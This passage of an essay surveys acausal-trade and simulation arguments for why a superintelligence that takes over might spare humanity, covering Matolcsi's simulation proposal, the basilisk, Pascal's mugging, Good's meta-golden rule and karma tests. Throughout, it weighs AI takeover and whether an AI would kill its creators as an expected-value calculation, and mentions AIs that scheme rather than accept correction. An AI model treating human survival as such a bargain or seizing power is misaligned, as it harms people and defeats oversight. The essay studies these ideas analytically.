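or p₊ > (1 + 9p₋)/11. With no hostile simulators, this gives the familiar threshold of 1/11. If the AI gives a 5% chance to hostile simulators, it needs about 13% confidence in merciful ones, and if it gives hostile ones 10%, it needs about 17%. Rivals therefore don't have to match Matolcsi's simulators to weaken the deal, but a few unlikely ones won't ruin it.

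### Who would bother to simulate us?

The AI might give up much less than a planet by sparing its creators. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky estimated that a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its solar energy by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. He didn't think this was a reason for hope. *Alignment by default*, a LessWrong post written in reply, argues that the AI should assign a much higher probability than that to being in a simulation that tests whether it will spare its creators. The post also argues that the AI should refuse to lower this estimate when it finds evidence that its world is real. An AI that became ruthless on finding such evidence would be unsafe to release, so a good test would check for this.

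If the reward for passing is worth as much as everything the AI would otherwise own, p₊ only has to exceed p₋ by 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose p₊, the chance of merciful testers, is one in a million. Hostile testers could then cancel their influence only if p₋ were within 0.045% of p₊. But if hostile testers were more likely by the same margin, the AI would have a reason to kill people it might otherwise have ignored. Because sparing people takes so little of what the AI would own, its choice depends almost entirely on which group of simulators is more likely, rather than on how likely either group is.

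One commenter lists other things simulators might be testing, such as the AI's willingness to kill its creators, its design for the solar collectors, or its skill at achieving its own goals. The post's author replies with tests that could favour leaving people alone, such as whether the AI can trade with its creators or do nothing. The commenter isn't persuaded, because an AI could trade with people and then kill them. Human survival is a very specific outcome, and few tests would require it.

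That is true, but a test that doesn't require human survival needn't penalise it either. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that simulators are testing the AI's solar collectors and will reward it in proportion to the energy collected. Leaving a gap in the collectors so that sunlight reaches the Earth reduces the expected reward by 0.001 × 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 4.5 × 10⁻¹³, of the full reward. A one-in-a-billion chance of an equal reward for mercy is worth over 2,000 times as much. The post also argues, without the numbers, that in most simulations our deaths would be a by-product that the AI could avoid while giving up almost nothing.

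The commenter has two better examples. A more powerful AI might simulate other AIs to find the best way to get rid of humanity, then adopt the most successful one's plan. Or a game company might be testing computer-controlled characters and release only the top performer. The whole purpose of the first test is killing people, and in the second, an AI with close rivals could lose the entire prize if it performed slightly worse. The author considers simulations for entertainment unlikely, since a simulation is more useful the closer it is to reality. The commenter expects them to be common, perhaps the majority, because people already use similar technology mostly for fun. By the end, the author claims only to be "approximately completely unsure" what an AI would do.

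Another reply in the thread points out that an AI would have to weigh the tiny chance of being in a simulation against other tiny chances. The surviving humans might build a second AI, or the delay in building the collectors might leave the first AI exposed to aliens or a nearby supernova. These risks would matter less to an AI that could quickly take complete control of the solar system, so a stronger AI might be more likely to spare us.

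Matolcsi has a more definite reason to expect the merciful simulators to outweigh their rivals. He claims that an AI would soon think of Earth's descendants as possible simulators. These could be humanity's heirs or an AI that replaced humanity, but he thinks the heirs have at least as good a reason to simulate Earth. The chance that the simulators are friendly should then be at least as high as humanity's chance of winning. He concedes that the AI might think of so many other possible simulators that it became radically uncertain what they wanted. It might then ignore them all or obey the most likely one, but he doubts that many would be as likely as humanity's heirs.

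*Our Reality*, another LessWrong post, disagrees about which simulator is most likely. It proposes that a paperclip maximiser runs our world to learn what kinds of superintelligence it may meet as it expands through space. Evolved species are less varied than the AIs they might build, so the maximiser can simulate many species and see what AIs they build. Knowing its future rivals' values would help it decide how much of its resources to devote to weapons, and might let it trade with them before they met. The post argues that this would explain why we live so close to the arrival of superintelligence, and why our world contains so much suffering, since a paperclip maximiser wouldn't care about it.

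The post also lists ways it could be wrong. Superintelligences might be predictable without simulations, an efficient simulation might contain nobody conscious, or the maximiser might expect never to meet a rival. One commenter objects that engineers don't simulate cars molecule by molecule, and that a much cruder model of Earth would be enough to show what AI we would build. Another notes that a friendly superintelligence would also want to know whom it would meet, so we can infer little about who runs the simulation from its purpose. Robert Miles, who had made a similar suggestion, doesn't take it very seriously. He thinks a simulation like this would be most useful if it had the same physics as base reality, so we should do the same things whether or not we are in one.

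Even if the post is right, its paperclip maximiser is a weak rival to Matolcsi's simulators. It wants accurate information about what AIs do, so it has no reason to reward them for killing people. The post predicts that the maximiser will end or reset the simulation once humans lose control to a superintelligence, in which case the AI gets nothing, whatever it does. The maximiser therefore adds nothing to p₋R₋. An AI might still want future rivals to think it too ruthless to exploit. But a commenter on *Alignment by default* suggests that established superintelligences might distrust an AI that wiped out its creators and destroy it on sight.

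The argument from suffering may be more informative for us than for an AI. Matolcsi wants everyone in his simulations to end up glad to have existed, and would prefer the humans in them to be unconscious or played by willing actors. Suppose kind and indifferent simulators run equally many worlds like ours, but real suffering occurs in only a tenth of the kind simulators' worlds and in all of the indifferent simulators' worlds. People who know they are suffering should then think an indifferent simulator ten times as likely as a kind one. An AI watching them can't make the same inference because it can't tell whether their suffering is real, but it could learn something from its own suffering. Matolcsi admits that an AI whose life was constant misery might conclude that nobody like him would have simulated it, and feel free to kill everyone. He sees no way to prevent this without creating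 miserable AIs on purpose, which he refuses to do.

### Dr. Evil and the brain race

Some simulators might punish agents instead of rewarding them, and an agent may have good reason to treat punishments differently. Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on what the proposer would have done if it had known that nobody could respond. A proposal is a threat if refusing it leaves the target worse off than in that case, and an offer if refusing leaves the target no worse off and accepting leaves it better off. A blackmailer is making a threat, because he would have no reason to publish photographs of someone who could never receive his letters. A grocer is making an offer, because she would keep her groceries if she couldn't reach any customers.

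By this test, the philosophers are making a threat when they tell Dr. Evil that they will torture his duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. They would have no reason to create the duplicate, let alone torture him, if neither man could respond. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), Elga calls the duplicate Dup and stipulates that Dr. Evil knows the message is true.

Elga argues that Dr. Evil should be exactly 50% confident that he is Dup. His argument uses a man called Al, whom researchers duplicate overnight. They also toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, which has no effect on the duplication. Al wakes up unsure whether he is Al or the duplicate, and Elga makes three claims about what he should believe:

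- His credence in heads should be 10%.
- It should still be 10% if he learns that he is Al.
- It should still be 10% if he learns that *either* he is Al and the coin landed heads, *or* he is the duplicate and it landed tails.

The second claim makes "Al and tails" nine times as likely as "Al and heads". The third makes "duplicate and tails" nine times as likely as "Al and heads" too, so the two tails cases are equally likely. Since tails has a 90% chance in total, each gets 45%. "Al and heads" then gets 5%, which leaves 5% for "duplicate and heads". Al should therefore be 50% confident that he is Al.

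The third claim is the controversial one. Elga defends it with a version in which the researchers let only one man wake up, Al if the coin lands heads and the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes up remembers being Al. If he trusted that memory, he would be confident of heads, even though Al knew the night before that somebody with the memory would wake up either way. Elga thinks the man has learned nothing about the coin and should remain 10% confident of heads.

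In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), Weatherson objects that principles of this kind usually confuse risk with uncertainty. A gambler who bets on a fair coin faces a risk with known odds, but Dr. Evil may have no basis for any particular odds. If he has no definite credence that he is Dup, he can't do the calculation that favors surrender. Weatherson also argues that Elga's principle leads to incoherent views in some paradoxical cases.

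Elga's principle is also narrower than the simulation argument requires. It applies only to people with indistinguishable experiences in the same possible world. Elga thinks it would be absurd to extend it to different possible worlds, because each of us would then have to give as much credence to being a deluded brain in a vat as to being a normal person. An AI doesn't know whether humanity's heirs or hostile simulators exist, and it can't use Elga's principle to work out how likely they are. The principle helps only once the AI is confident that they exist in the same reality and are simulating AIs with experiences just like its own.

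If Elga is right, the side that makes the most copies can win. Suppose that destroying the Earth is worth E to Dr. Evil, and that torture is as bad as T. The philosophers make m duplicates and will torture them if they don't surrender. Dr. Evil has protected himself in advance by making k brains in vats with the same experiences, all of which face torture if they *do* surrender. He should be equally confident of being any one of these 1 + m + k minds, so he should surrender when

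(m − k)T > E.

With one duplicate and no brains, Dr. Evil surrenders if torture would be worse than giving up his plan. If there are also a few hundred brains, he doesn't surrender. The philosophers could then make thousands of duplicates, and Dr. Evil could respond with millions of brains. Elga calls this a "brain race" and is uncomfortable with the idea that the fate of the Earth should depend on it. The net incentive is again (m − k)T, with punishments in place of rewards.

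Lucius Bushnaq, commenting under Matolcsi's post, predicts a similar race between humanity's heirs and the AIs they are trying to influence. An AI that took over could run simulations in which ruthless AIs prosper. If humanity wins in only 1% of histories and runs 1,000 simulations in each, there are 99 times as many AI victories as human ones, so each victorious AI needs only about ten simulations to match humanity's total. The simulations could also need little computing power, because they only have to fool a young AI.

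Matolcsi replies that rewarding the AIs takes most of the resources, and that humans who want to save the Earth would outbid an AI that just wants more planets. He could make a stronger argument about an AI that wants paperclips. A victorious paperclip-maker can't usefully reward a simulated version of itself, because any planet it hands over would have become paperclips anyway. The young AI can foresee this, so R₋ is zero however many simulations there are. Humanity's heirs can offer a useful reward, because their planets would otherwise have been used for something else. The race is more worrying if the AI wants to survive. Matolcsi admits that such an AI might conquer the universe, simulate its own youth many times and grant every copy eternal life. He doesn't know how to reason about this strategy, but he thinks the AI would still do well to spare humans, because doing so takes so few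 resources.

Bushnaq himself suspects that the race won't happen. He compares humanity and the AI to Bob and Alice, who are about to fight over a pie that Alice will probably win. Bob can negotiate for a slice roughly proportional to his small chance of winning, but promising to simulate Alice later doesn't make the slice bigger. It's unclear whether that slice would keep humanity alive for a billion years or only one year.

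### Is Matolcsi's proposal a threat?

Soares thinks that Matolcsi's simulations have no influence on some AIs and are a threat to others. An AI that cares about the world outside its own senses has no reason to care how many of its instances are simulated. An AI that cares about its own experiences, weighted by how many instances have them, would prefer that nobody had made the simulations. Soares says that a sane AI of this kind would treat the proposal as a threat and ignore it.

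The test from the blackmailer and the grocer supports him about these AIs. If no AI could respond, humanity's heirs would have no reason to run the simulations. Suppose an AI cares about its average welfare across all its instances, and would have a welfare of 100 in base reality. The heirs create nine simulated instances and give each one that refuses the deal a server that provides a welfare of 1. If the AI refuses, its average falls to 10.9, which is much worse than if the heirs had done nothing. A paperclip maximiser loses nothing by refusing, because the heirs were never going to turn their planets into paperclips. By this test, the same simulations are a threat to the first AI but an offer to the paperclip maximiser.

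Matolcsi answers that most AIs would be glad the simulations existed. He wants every simulated AI to benefit from being created, partly for moral reasons and partly so that an AI won't class his proposal as a threat. Even those that refuse can therefore expect a server. But he is comparing their lives with never having existed, which is the wrong comparison for an AI that might be in base reality. Without the simulations, an AI that wants only to survive would almost certainly do so. If the simulations exist and it is 1% confident that it is in one, its chance of surviving if it harms humans is at most 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.25, or 99.25%, because Matolcsi would give it no more than a one-in-four chance inside the simulation. This part of his plan is a mild threat, although an AI that really was simulated would owe its existence to the plan.

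Habryka thinks that fooling young superintelligences would probably provoke retaliation from mature ones. Matolcsi denies that he is trying to fool anyone into acting against their interests.

Benson-Tilsen's advice to avoid severely *offending* animals' gods is also ambiguous, though it sounds more like fear of punishment than hope of reward. If a Corvid-god simulated us for its own reasons, it would be making a threat if it would shut us down for harming crows, and an offer if it would give us an extra planet for protecting them. Someone who ignores threats on principle could disregard the threat but would still have to consider the offer.

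Offers are hard to tell from threats, which is a good reason to heed Shlegeris's warning against firm commitments. Matolcsi agrees that he shouldn't make a blanket promise before anyone knows how to handle blackmail. But he doesn't want to promise only to think about it, in case his future self no longer feels the same way. As a compromise, he suggests that he would carry out the scheme if it had no serious further drawbacks and its advantages and disadvantages still looked about the same as in 2024.

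An uncertain promise may be enough. A commenter called avturchin suggests that a young AI wouldn't know whether humans would keep their word, so it would put the chance that they would at one half. A promise of ten planets would then be worth five, and the AI would need to be one-sixth confident that it was in a simulation run by humanity's heirs, rather than one-eleventh. Greenblatt doesn't think commitments matter much, except under fairly narrow assumptions.

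A rigid promise by the heirs to reward only AIs that took over and then showed mercy could also encourage an AI to take over in order to qualify. Matolcsi therefore adds a rule for AIs that could have schemed but let their developers correct their values instead. The heirs would save a copy of such an AI from before the correction, revive it, and reward it at least as well as one that seized power and handed it to an aligned successor.

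### Ignoring extortion

Acausal extortion is a threat from someone who can't contact the victim. The best-known example is Roko's basilisk, a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help to create it. It is named after the LessWrong user who described it in 2010. The AI can't send messages from the future, so the threat reaches only those who work it out for themselves.

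The main argument for ignoring such a threat is that extortion benefits the extorter only if victims give in. Let y be the chance that a victim gives in, g what the extorter gains if that happens, and k what it gives up to make the threat credible, including by carrying out any punishments. A rational extorter makes the threat only when yg > k. If it can predict that a victim will never give in, y is zero and it has no reason to threaten them. But someone who gives in to one threat encourages every other extorter that can predict their behavior.

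This argument doesn't depend on how likely the basilisk is, but it assumes that the extorter responds to predictions. Some extorters might threaten everyone regardless, perhaps because they committed themselves before considering who would refuse. A victim who refused such an extorter would suffer for it. This is another reason to be wary of early commitments, because if one side has committed to punishing and the other to refusing, the extorter carries out the threat and neither side gains.

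Humans are also protected by their own ignorance. A basilisk would prefer that people believe in the punishment without its having to use resources to carry it out, and nobody today can model a superintelligence closely enough to tell whether it would follow through. Once the AI exists, it can't change what people did earlier, so punishing them would waste resources. An AI that followed an updateless policy might still punish them, but only if their choices had depended on whether it really had that policy. A vague fear of future AIs doesn't create that dependence.

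A second AI could also punish anyone who helped the first. Someone frightened of the basilisk might reply that the two threats don't cancel exactly, because the first AI is more famous and so more likely to have influenced people, and that even a 1% chance of torture is worth avoiding. But fame among humans is very weak evidence about which AI will eventually exist, and giving in to one extorter may attract others. The basilisk's demand is also hard to interpret, since nobody knows which actions would bring about which AI.

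Much of this applies to generous simulators as well. They too would prefer the AI to believe in a reward without having to provide it, and a young AI can't check whether they would. However, if everyone knows that an agent always refuses, it benefits from receiving fewer threats but also misses out on offers. An agent that can tell the two apart should therefore ignore the threats and consider the offers. This distinction probably doesn't apply to a human thinking about a Corvid-god, who has made no proposal of any kind.

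These defences are weakest between superintelligences, which might model one another well enough to know which threats are real. Humanity's successors could face a kind of extortion that can't yet affect us, particularly if they have become known for honouring acausal deals.

### Large promises and small probabilities

An agent that responds to unseen simulators may end up obeying whichever ones it happens to imagine. Greenblatt says that humans shouldn't expect to be better than anyone else at scamming AIs. An AI that would give up a planet because someone promised to run enough simulations might lose everything it had to others who promised more.

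Matolcsi partly accepts this, and says that "outer gods" might eventually exploit an AI that reasoned causally. But he says humanity's heirs could well be the first simulators it thinks of, so it would already have bound itself not to harm humans by the time it made foolish deals with others. This would be enough for his purposes, but our safety would then depend on which simulator the AI thought of first, since it could bind itself just as firmly to killing us if that simulator were hostile.

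Large promises make the problem worse. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a mugger claims powers from outside our universe and offers to save N lives for $5, or threatens to end them. If the victim's credence in the claim doesn't fall as N grows, the mugger can always win by naming a bigger number. A simulator could do the same to an AI by promising more galaxies. An earlier calculation about crocodile-gods has this weakness, because in it a reward of a million times the sacrifice makes up for a tiny share of histories.

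The economist Robin Hanson suggested that people should doubt such claims in proportion to the number of lives at stake, since very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of so many others. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, reaches a similar result by counting an agent's copies. A universe with room for N people also has room for a great many liars, pranks, dreams and hallucinations, and their number should grow with N. The chance that a given mugger is genuine is therefore roughly k/N for some constant k, and the expected number of lives saved is

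N × k/N = k,

whatever number the mugger names. If k is one in a million, paying $5 is like paying $5 million to save a life, and most people could find a better charity.

Yudkowsky describes a harder case in which the mugger, a "Matrix Lord", opens a fiery portal in the sky to prove that he is serious. A fixed penalty on large claims might force the victim to disbelieve the mugger whatever the evidence, which Yudkowsky thinks may be wrong. Tomasik can accept that the portal is excellent evidence that the mugger has strange powers. But for every Matrix Lord who really lets one person decide the fate of so many, there may be many others who are joking or testing their software.

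The same reasoning could limit what simulators can achieve with promises. A civilisation rich enough to give a million planets to one AI could instead simulate a vast number of AIs that wrongly expect a reward. If the chance of a genuine payment falls in proportion to its size, p₊R₊ stays the same however much the simulators offer. The same limit would apply to a hostile simulator's promises. But the argument needs these disappointed AIs to exist, and it isn't obvious that anyone would run them all. Matolcsi's ten planets are modest enough that the problem hardly arises, while a Corvid-god's offer of a galaxy is much more suspect.

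Matolcsi also describes what he calls the exact inverse of Pascal's wager. In it, we are probably in a simulation, where we can hope for at most a server and perhaps a few planets, but if we are in base reality, we could settle a whole universe. So "God almost certainly exists", but we should act as though he didn't, because much more depends on what we do if he doesn't. Tomasik quotes a similar remark attributed to Michael Vassar, that someone who thinks he is Napoleon should act like Napoleon even if everyone else who thinks so is in a mental institution, because his actions matter a great deal if he is right.

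Matolcsi isn't convinced by the inverse wager because the simulators' universe could be vastly larger than ours, possibly infinite, so even a tiny part of it might be worth more than everything in ours. This is the mugger's reasoning again, with the size of an unseen universe in place of the number of lives. Matolcsi says he sometimes tries to pray in case the simulators answer, though he doesn't expect it to work.

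Tomasik draws a different lesson, which gives people a reason to help animals without guessing what any simulator wants. Many altruists think influencing the distant future is overwhelmingly important because so many beings may live in it. But if most of our copies are in short simulations, those copies have no distant future to influence, while any help they give to those around them is repeated in every copy. If influencing the future seemed a billion times as valuable as helping animals now, and each of us had a million copies in short simulations, the ratio would fall to about a thousand. Tomasik's own rough calculation still puts the distant future several orders of magnitude ahead, but he thinks the question remains open.

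His example of short-term help is replacing lawns with gravel so that fewer insects live and suffer. The copies receive no reward for this, so rival simulators have nothing to outbid. The argument requires that the simulators include insects and that the simulated insects can suffer.

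## From single bargains to a general rule for treating the weak

Anyone who tries to please unseen powers one at a time has to guess what each wants, and a robin's god may want the opposite of what a Corvid-god wants. A general rule that the strong should treat the weak as they would wish to be treated by the stronger might make the guessing unnecessary. Powerful beings may disagree about crows, but most could meet something stronger than themselves and would want it to be gentle. Under this rule, humans would be kind to crows and an AI would be kind to humans, without anyone needing to know what crows' descendants value. But the strong would still need a reason to follow the rule.

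### Good's meta-golden rule

The rule is usually credited to I. J. Good, a British statistician who predicted in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would cause an "intelligence explosion". The evidence that Good stated the rule is second-hand. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, paraphrases Good's "Meta-Golden Rule" as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge clearly remembered hearing about it in the 1960s but couldn't find the source, and he asked for help in his list of sources.

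Vinge mentions the rule while imagining what might become of human-like minds in a world run by superhuman ones, and he asks readers to think of the different ways people relate to animals. He calls the rule wonderful and paradoxical, but admits that most of his friends don't believe it and that its game-theoretic payoff is hard to articulate. The ordinary golden rule has an obvious payoff because someone who receives help today can return it tomorrow. Under Good's rule, help goes only from the stronger to the weaker. A crow can't return the favor to the human who spares it, and a being strong enough to threaten humanity owes crows nothing.

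The Roman philosopher Seneca, in *On Master and Slave*, gave almost the same advice in the first century, and he did give a self-interested reason for it. He tells a friend to treat his slaves as the friend would want his own betters to treat him. He expects the objection "But I have no master", and answers that his friend is still young and may yet have one. Plato and Diogenes both became captives, and Seneca had seen a former slave, Callistus, turn away the master who once put him up for sale. On this argument, people should be kind to those below them because they may one day change places with them.

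This payoff leaves out animals, since a mule, unlike a slave, can never become a master. In the same letter, Seneca approves of his friend for scolding his slaves without whipping them, and remarks that "only dumb animals need the thong".

Applying the rule across species is also awkward. *Xenology*, a textbook on extraterrestrial life, reports that the space lawyer Andrew Haley objected in 1956 to applying the golden rule to aliens, because he thought it goes wrong between intelligent beings of different natures. A person who treated crows as people like to be treated would offer them houses and the vote. The obvious remedy is to reason that we would want a superior to pay attention to *our* wishes, so we should pay attention to the crows'. This makes the rule easier to follow than a bargain with a Corvid-god, because we only have to study living crows.

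### A chain of unequal agents

Bostrom's remark about simulators who reward good conduct, in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, was an early attempt to state the benefit of a general rule. Simulators may have simulators of their own, so even the civilisation at the top of the chain, which he calls the basement, can't be sure it isn't simulated. This gives it a reason to behave well, which strengthens everyone else's reason, and so on in a "truly virtuous circle". Bostrom thinks this might create a kind of universal ethical imperative that everyone would obey out of self-interest.

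A chain of three agents is enough to test the idea. The top agent has power over the middle one, and the middle one has power over the bottom one. Being kind to the agent below lowers an agent's payoff by 1, and receiving kindness raises it by 10. The bottom agent has nobody in its power, so only the other two have a choice. Suppose those two reason so similarly that they will choose alike.

| | Both are unkind | Both are kind |
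|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | −1 |
| **Middle** | 0 | 9 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 10 |

An agent that thinks it equally likely to be at the top or in the middle expects ½ × (−1) + ½ × 9 = 4 from kindness, and nothing from unkindness. More generally, let t be its credence that it is at the top, c the cost of kindness, and B the value of receiving it. Let r be how much more likely the agent above is to be kind if this agent is kind. Kindness pays when

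(1 − t)rB > c.

If t is 1/2, r must be above 1/5. With perfect correlation, t can be as high as 90%. But if t is 1, the left-hand side is zero however large B and r are, so an agent that is sure it is at the top loses 1 by being kind and gets nothing back.

This failure spreads down the chain. If the top agent can always tell where it is, the middle agent infers from its own uncertainty that it is in the middle. It also infers that the agent above has no reason to be kind, so its own kindness is no longer evidence of kindness from above. The middle agent then has no incentive to be kind either, and the bottom agent gets nothing, even though only the top agent began with any certainty.

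The chain can survive some risk of this. If the top agent discovers its position with probability q, an agent that has made no such discovery is in the middle with probability 1/(2 − q), and the agent above it is equally ignorant with probability 1 − q. Its expected gain from kindness is

10(1 − q)/(2 − q) − 1,

which is positive as long as q is below 8/9.

An updateless agent would be kind even after finding itself at the top, because a policy of kindness was worth 4 on average before it learned its position. But as in the counterfactual mugging, an agent that cares only about outcomes from its actual position can keep its 1.

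If the top agent is kind whatever the middle one does, a causal reasoner in the middle has no reason to be kind, because it receives its 10 anyway and saves 1 by being unkind. Causal reasoners therefore need a conditional rule, under which the strong reward only those who are kind to agents weaker still. Let x be the chance that whoever is above applies this rule. With t at one half, the middle agent has a reason to be kind only if ½ × x × 10 > 1, so x must be above 20%. If everyone begins by thinking that x is 30%, everyone has a reason to be kind, and the expectation can strengthen itself in the virtuous circle Bostrom describes. If everyone begins at 10%, nobody has a reason to be kind and the same feedback works in reverse, so something else has to raise the expectation above 20% before the virtuous circle can start.

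Kindness also costs more when there are more of the weak. Suppose each strong agent has k weaker ones in its power and that kindness costs 1 for each. For every agent at the top there are now k in the middle, so an agent that can't tell where it is has only a 1/(k + 1) chance of being at the top. With perfect correlation, it expects to gain

10k/(k + 1) − k.

The agent's expected net gain is 4 with one dependant, about 4.7 with two, and zero with nine. Beyond nine, the agent expects to lose more than it gains, even though it grows more confident that someone is above it. A person who eats two dozen chickens a year is well past nine. But that person surely loses far less by giving up a chicken than a tenth of what they would gain if a superintelligence spared them, and the rule can cover many more animals when the gain is larger relative to the loss.

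### Norms instead of bargains

In *Acausal normalcy*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2023) thinks that people have paid too much attention to deals between pairs of civilisations that simulate each other. If civilisations A and B simulate each other, A's simulation of B has to contain B's simulation of A, and so on without end. Critch thinks each could instead write out an argument about the other, which would take much less computation and need not lead to an infinite regress.

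He illustrates this with a result in logic called Payor's Lemma. Let x be the statement that every civilisation in some group follows a certain norm, and let □x mean that x is provable. Each civilisation resolves to follow the norm if it can prove that x would be true if it were provable. Between them, these resolutions guarantee that □(□x → x) → x. The conclusion then takes six steps:

1. x → (□x → x), because a true statement follows from anything.
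2. □x → □(□x → x), because step 1 is provable, so any proof of x can be extended into a proof of □x → x.
3. □(□x → x) → x, which is the civilisations' resolution.
4. □x → x, from steps 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because the steps so far have proved □x → x.
6. x, from steps 3 and 5.

Every civilisation in the group follows the norm without having to simulate another. But each must know that the others have made the same resolution, or it can't use step 3. The proof also works for any norm, so a group of civilisations could use it to agree to spare the weak or to dismantle them for materials.

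Critch has other reasons for expecting the norms to be decent. A civilisation that provides what most civilisations value can hope for rewards from many at once, rather than from one distant partner. Civilisations can also influence what the others value or tolerate, for example by refusing to take part in certain trades. Critch's main candidate for a widely shared norm is respect for boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, garden fences and national borders. Respecting a boundary means getting consent from whoever is on the other side before crossing it. Aliens, for instance, should get our consent in some form before visiting Earth. He thinks moral philosophers have long been working out very rough versions of such norms.

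A reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* agrees that acausal trade would normally rely on abstract reasoning rather than literal simulation, and that it is useful to consider the acausal economy as a whole. The reviewer doubts that formal proofs are the right model, because searching for them is intractable and nobody knows how to extend these results far beyond simple programs playing a prisoner's dilemma. Human moral philosophy may also be a poor guide to what other civilisations want. Most of them could, for example, hate logarithmic spirals and have a norm against them that we have never heard of. The reviewer finds the idea of boundaries somewhat plausible but says that Critch has produced little compelling mathematics to support it.

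Critch strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey acausal norms, and he warns readers not to expect a solution to AI safety. Humans, after all, often treat one another badly. The reviewer adds that an agent with less to fear from others has less reason to be nice to them, which is the same problem that arises at the top of the chain.

Cooperation can also arise without any shared norm. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, begins with the evidential reasoner's case for cooperating with a near-copy, an idea Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality. If the universe is large enough, it contains many civilisations whose members reason like this. Someone who cares what happens there can take the inhabitants' values into account, which makes it more likely that the inhabitants do the same in return.

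Suppose that treating the weak well lowers an agent's utility by 1 unit and makes each of a million others 0.1 percentage points more likely to do the same. If each one that does so is worth 0.01 units to the agent, the expected gain is 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10 units. The correlation with each partner is tiny, but the gains add up because there are so many partners. A causal reasoner would count none of this gain, and agents that merely approve of superrationality may not reason similarly enough to be correlated at all.

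Opinions differ on how much the idea, now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds, matters in practice. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction to the subject, calls it potentially a crucial consideration for people trying to do good. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists work on it up to 2025 but notes that it is not currently one of the centre's research priorities.

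Under this kind of cooperation, the agent that receives help doesn't have to be the one that returns it. Suppose that A can help only B, B can help only C, and C can help only A. If each gives up 1 unit of value to give another 10, each ends up 9 units better off. If C loses its ability to help A, the circle becomes a chain with A at the top, and A has nothing to gain because no one can help it.

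Even an agent that is the strongest in its own history may have a reason to follow the rule if it cares about other histories. A paperclip-maker might be certain that nothing in its own history is stronger than it is, and still want paperclips in histories where humans won. Humans control what gets made in those histories, so it may have a reason to be kind to the humans it controls in its own. To be exempt from the rule, it would have to be sure that it is the strongest in every history, or not care about any history but its own.

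The rule can also help beings who can never be strong. Crows might have heirs who are powerful in some history and who care about crows. If hens have no such heirs anywhere, they can't take part in a circle, and Oesterheld holds that helping others brings superrational benefits only if those others are superrational cooperators too. Hens can still gain if some cooperators elsewhere want them to be well, since anyone who takes those cooperators' values into account will then look after hens. The hens' safety then depends on how many cooperators care about them and how much.

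### Making the top uncertain

If the rule fails for agents that are sure they are at the top, its supporters can try to keep them unsure. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025), a LessWrong post that builds on the proposals of Nelson and Matolcsi, describes a way to do this. An AI might be able to prove from mathematics alone that AIs always defeat the species that make them, and conclude that nobody like us could be running a simulation. The post argues that future humans could simulate minds and edit their thoughts so that the minds never notice certain parts of logic and believe in other parts that don't exist. An agent might then have what looks like a proof that it must rule its universe and still be wrong.

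In one example, the simulated rulers are a group of old ladies who have mastered wizardry. Whenever they try to work out from first principles whether magic should exist, the simulators edit their reasoning so that magic seems to follow. The simulators watch how the wizards treat the weak, replacing anyone the wizards torture with an actor. After a few years, the simulators bring the wizards into the real world and reveal the test. Wizards who showed some mercy receive control over a large share of resources, and the other wizards become ordinary citizens. The simulators don't punish the merciless wizards, because the simulators may be in a karma test themselves.

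The author concedes that a superintelligence would see all this as only a remote possibility, but it wouldn't have to give up much. If it devotes 0.0000001% of the universe to being kind and the reward for passing is worth one universe, a credence above one in a billion is enough to justify doing so. By the author's figure of 10²² stars within reach, that percentage is ten trillion stars.

One commenter objects that strange human behaviour is poor evidence of what is common in the universe, especially if humans behave that way only to influence an AI. The commenter adds that a powerful civilisation that had never faced a dangerous AI would have no reason to run karma tests. The author answers that any conflict in which one side feared total defeat could provide a reason. The commenter also doubts that humans will ever understand AI minds well enough to deceive every part of a superintelligence.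 The author replies that the test subjects can be much less clever than a superintelligence, and that a future friendly superintelligence could rewind any subject that became suspicious and edit out the discovery.

Matolcsi raises a more serious problem. An AI that can't trust logic also can't trust its reasoning about what its testers want. He normally considers "agent" a fairly natural concept, but he isn't sure that an AI in such total doubt could rely on it. The testers might, for example, be crystal-people who want nobody to break rocks. He adds that this objection applies to some extent to every simulation and acausal trade proposal.

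The author also claims an advantage over Matolcsi's original scheme, which achieves little if the mathematics of AI makes humanity fail in nearly all histories. A trade across the different ways that mathematics could turn out would insure against this. If making AI safe turns out to be easy, humans win and give something to the AIs that would otherwise have won. If it turns out to be hard, the AIs win and do the same for humans. Matolcsi agrees that such trades are worth attempting eventually, but thinks there is a decent chance they won't work at all.

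He would begin with a deal among the winners in histories that branched off from ours after the release of ChatGPT, some of them human groups and others AIs. Once they had learned to live together, they could deal with winners from earlier and earlier branches, and only much later with beings whose physics or logic was different. He expects each step to be harder than the last, because the partners become more alien and agree less about whom to include. Humans would reach a Corvid-god only once the branches went back tens of millions of years.

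### Who counts, and for how much

The karma author answers Matolcsi's question about rocks by saying that an AI should be kind to *all* weaker agents, in case its testers have a particular type in mind. There is enough room for the animals now alive. Ten trillion stars shared among ten quintillion insects, a common estimate of the number on Earth, would give each insect a millionth of a star. The author worries only that some weak agents might want others to be miserable, but evolution probably produces few of these. Matolcsi replies that beings with a different logic needn't have evolved. He adds that there isn't enough room for everyone if "agent" and "existing" are defined loosely enough, for example if the AI must also create agents who don't yet exist.

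A human acting from self-interest might prefer a narrower rule. If a superintelligence is going to spare every species that can build a civilisation, humans are already safe, and protecting crows as well adds nothing to their safety. Protecting crows helps humans only if the superintelligence might set its threshold above human abilities. It could be much further above humans than humans are above crows, so a rule that protects only those with abilities close to one's own is dangerous for humans to encourage. This is a reason to set the threshold low, but a weaker one for anyone confident that a superintelligence would value human abilities for their own sake.

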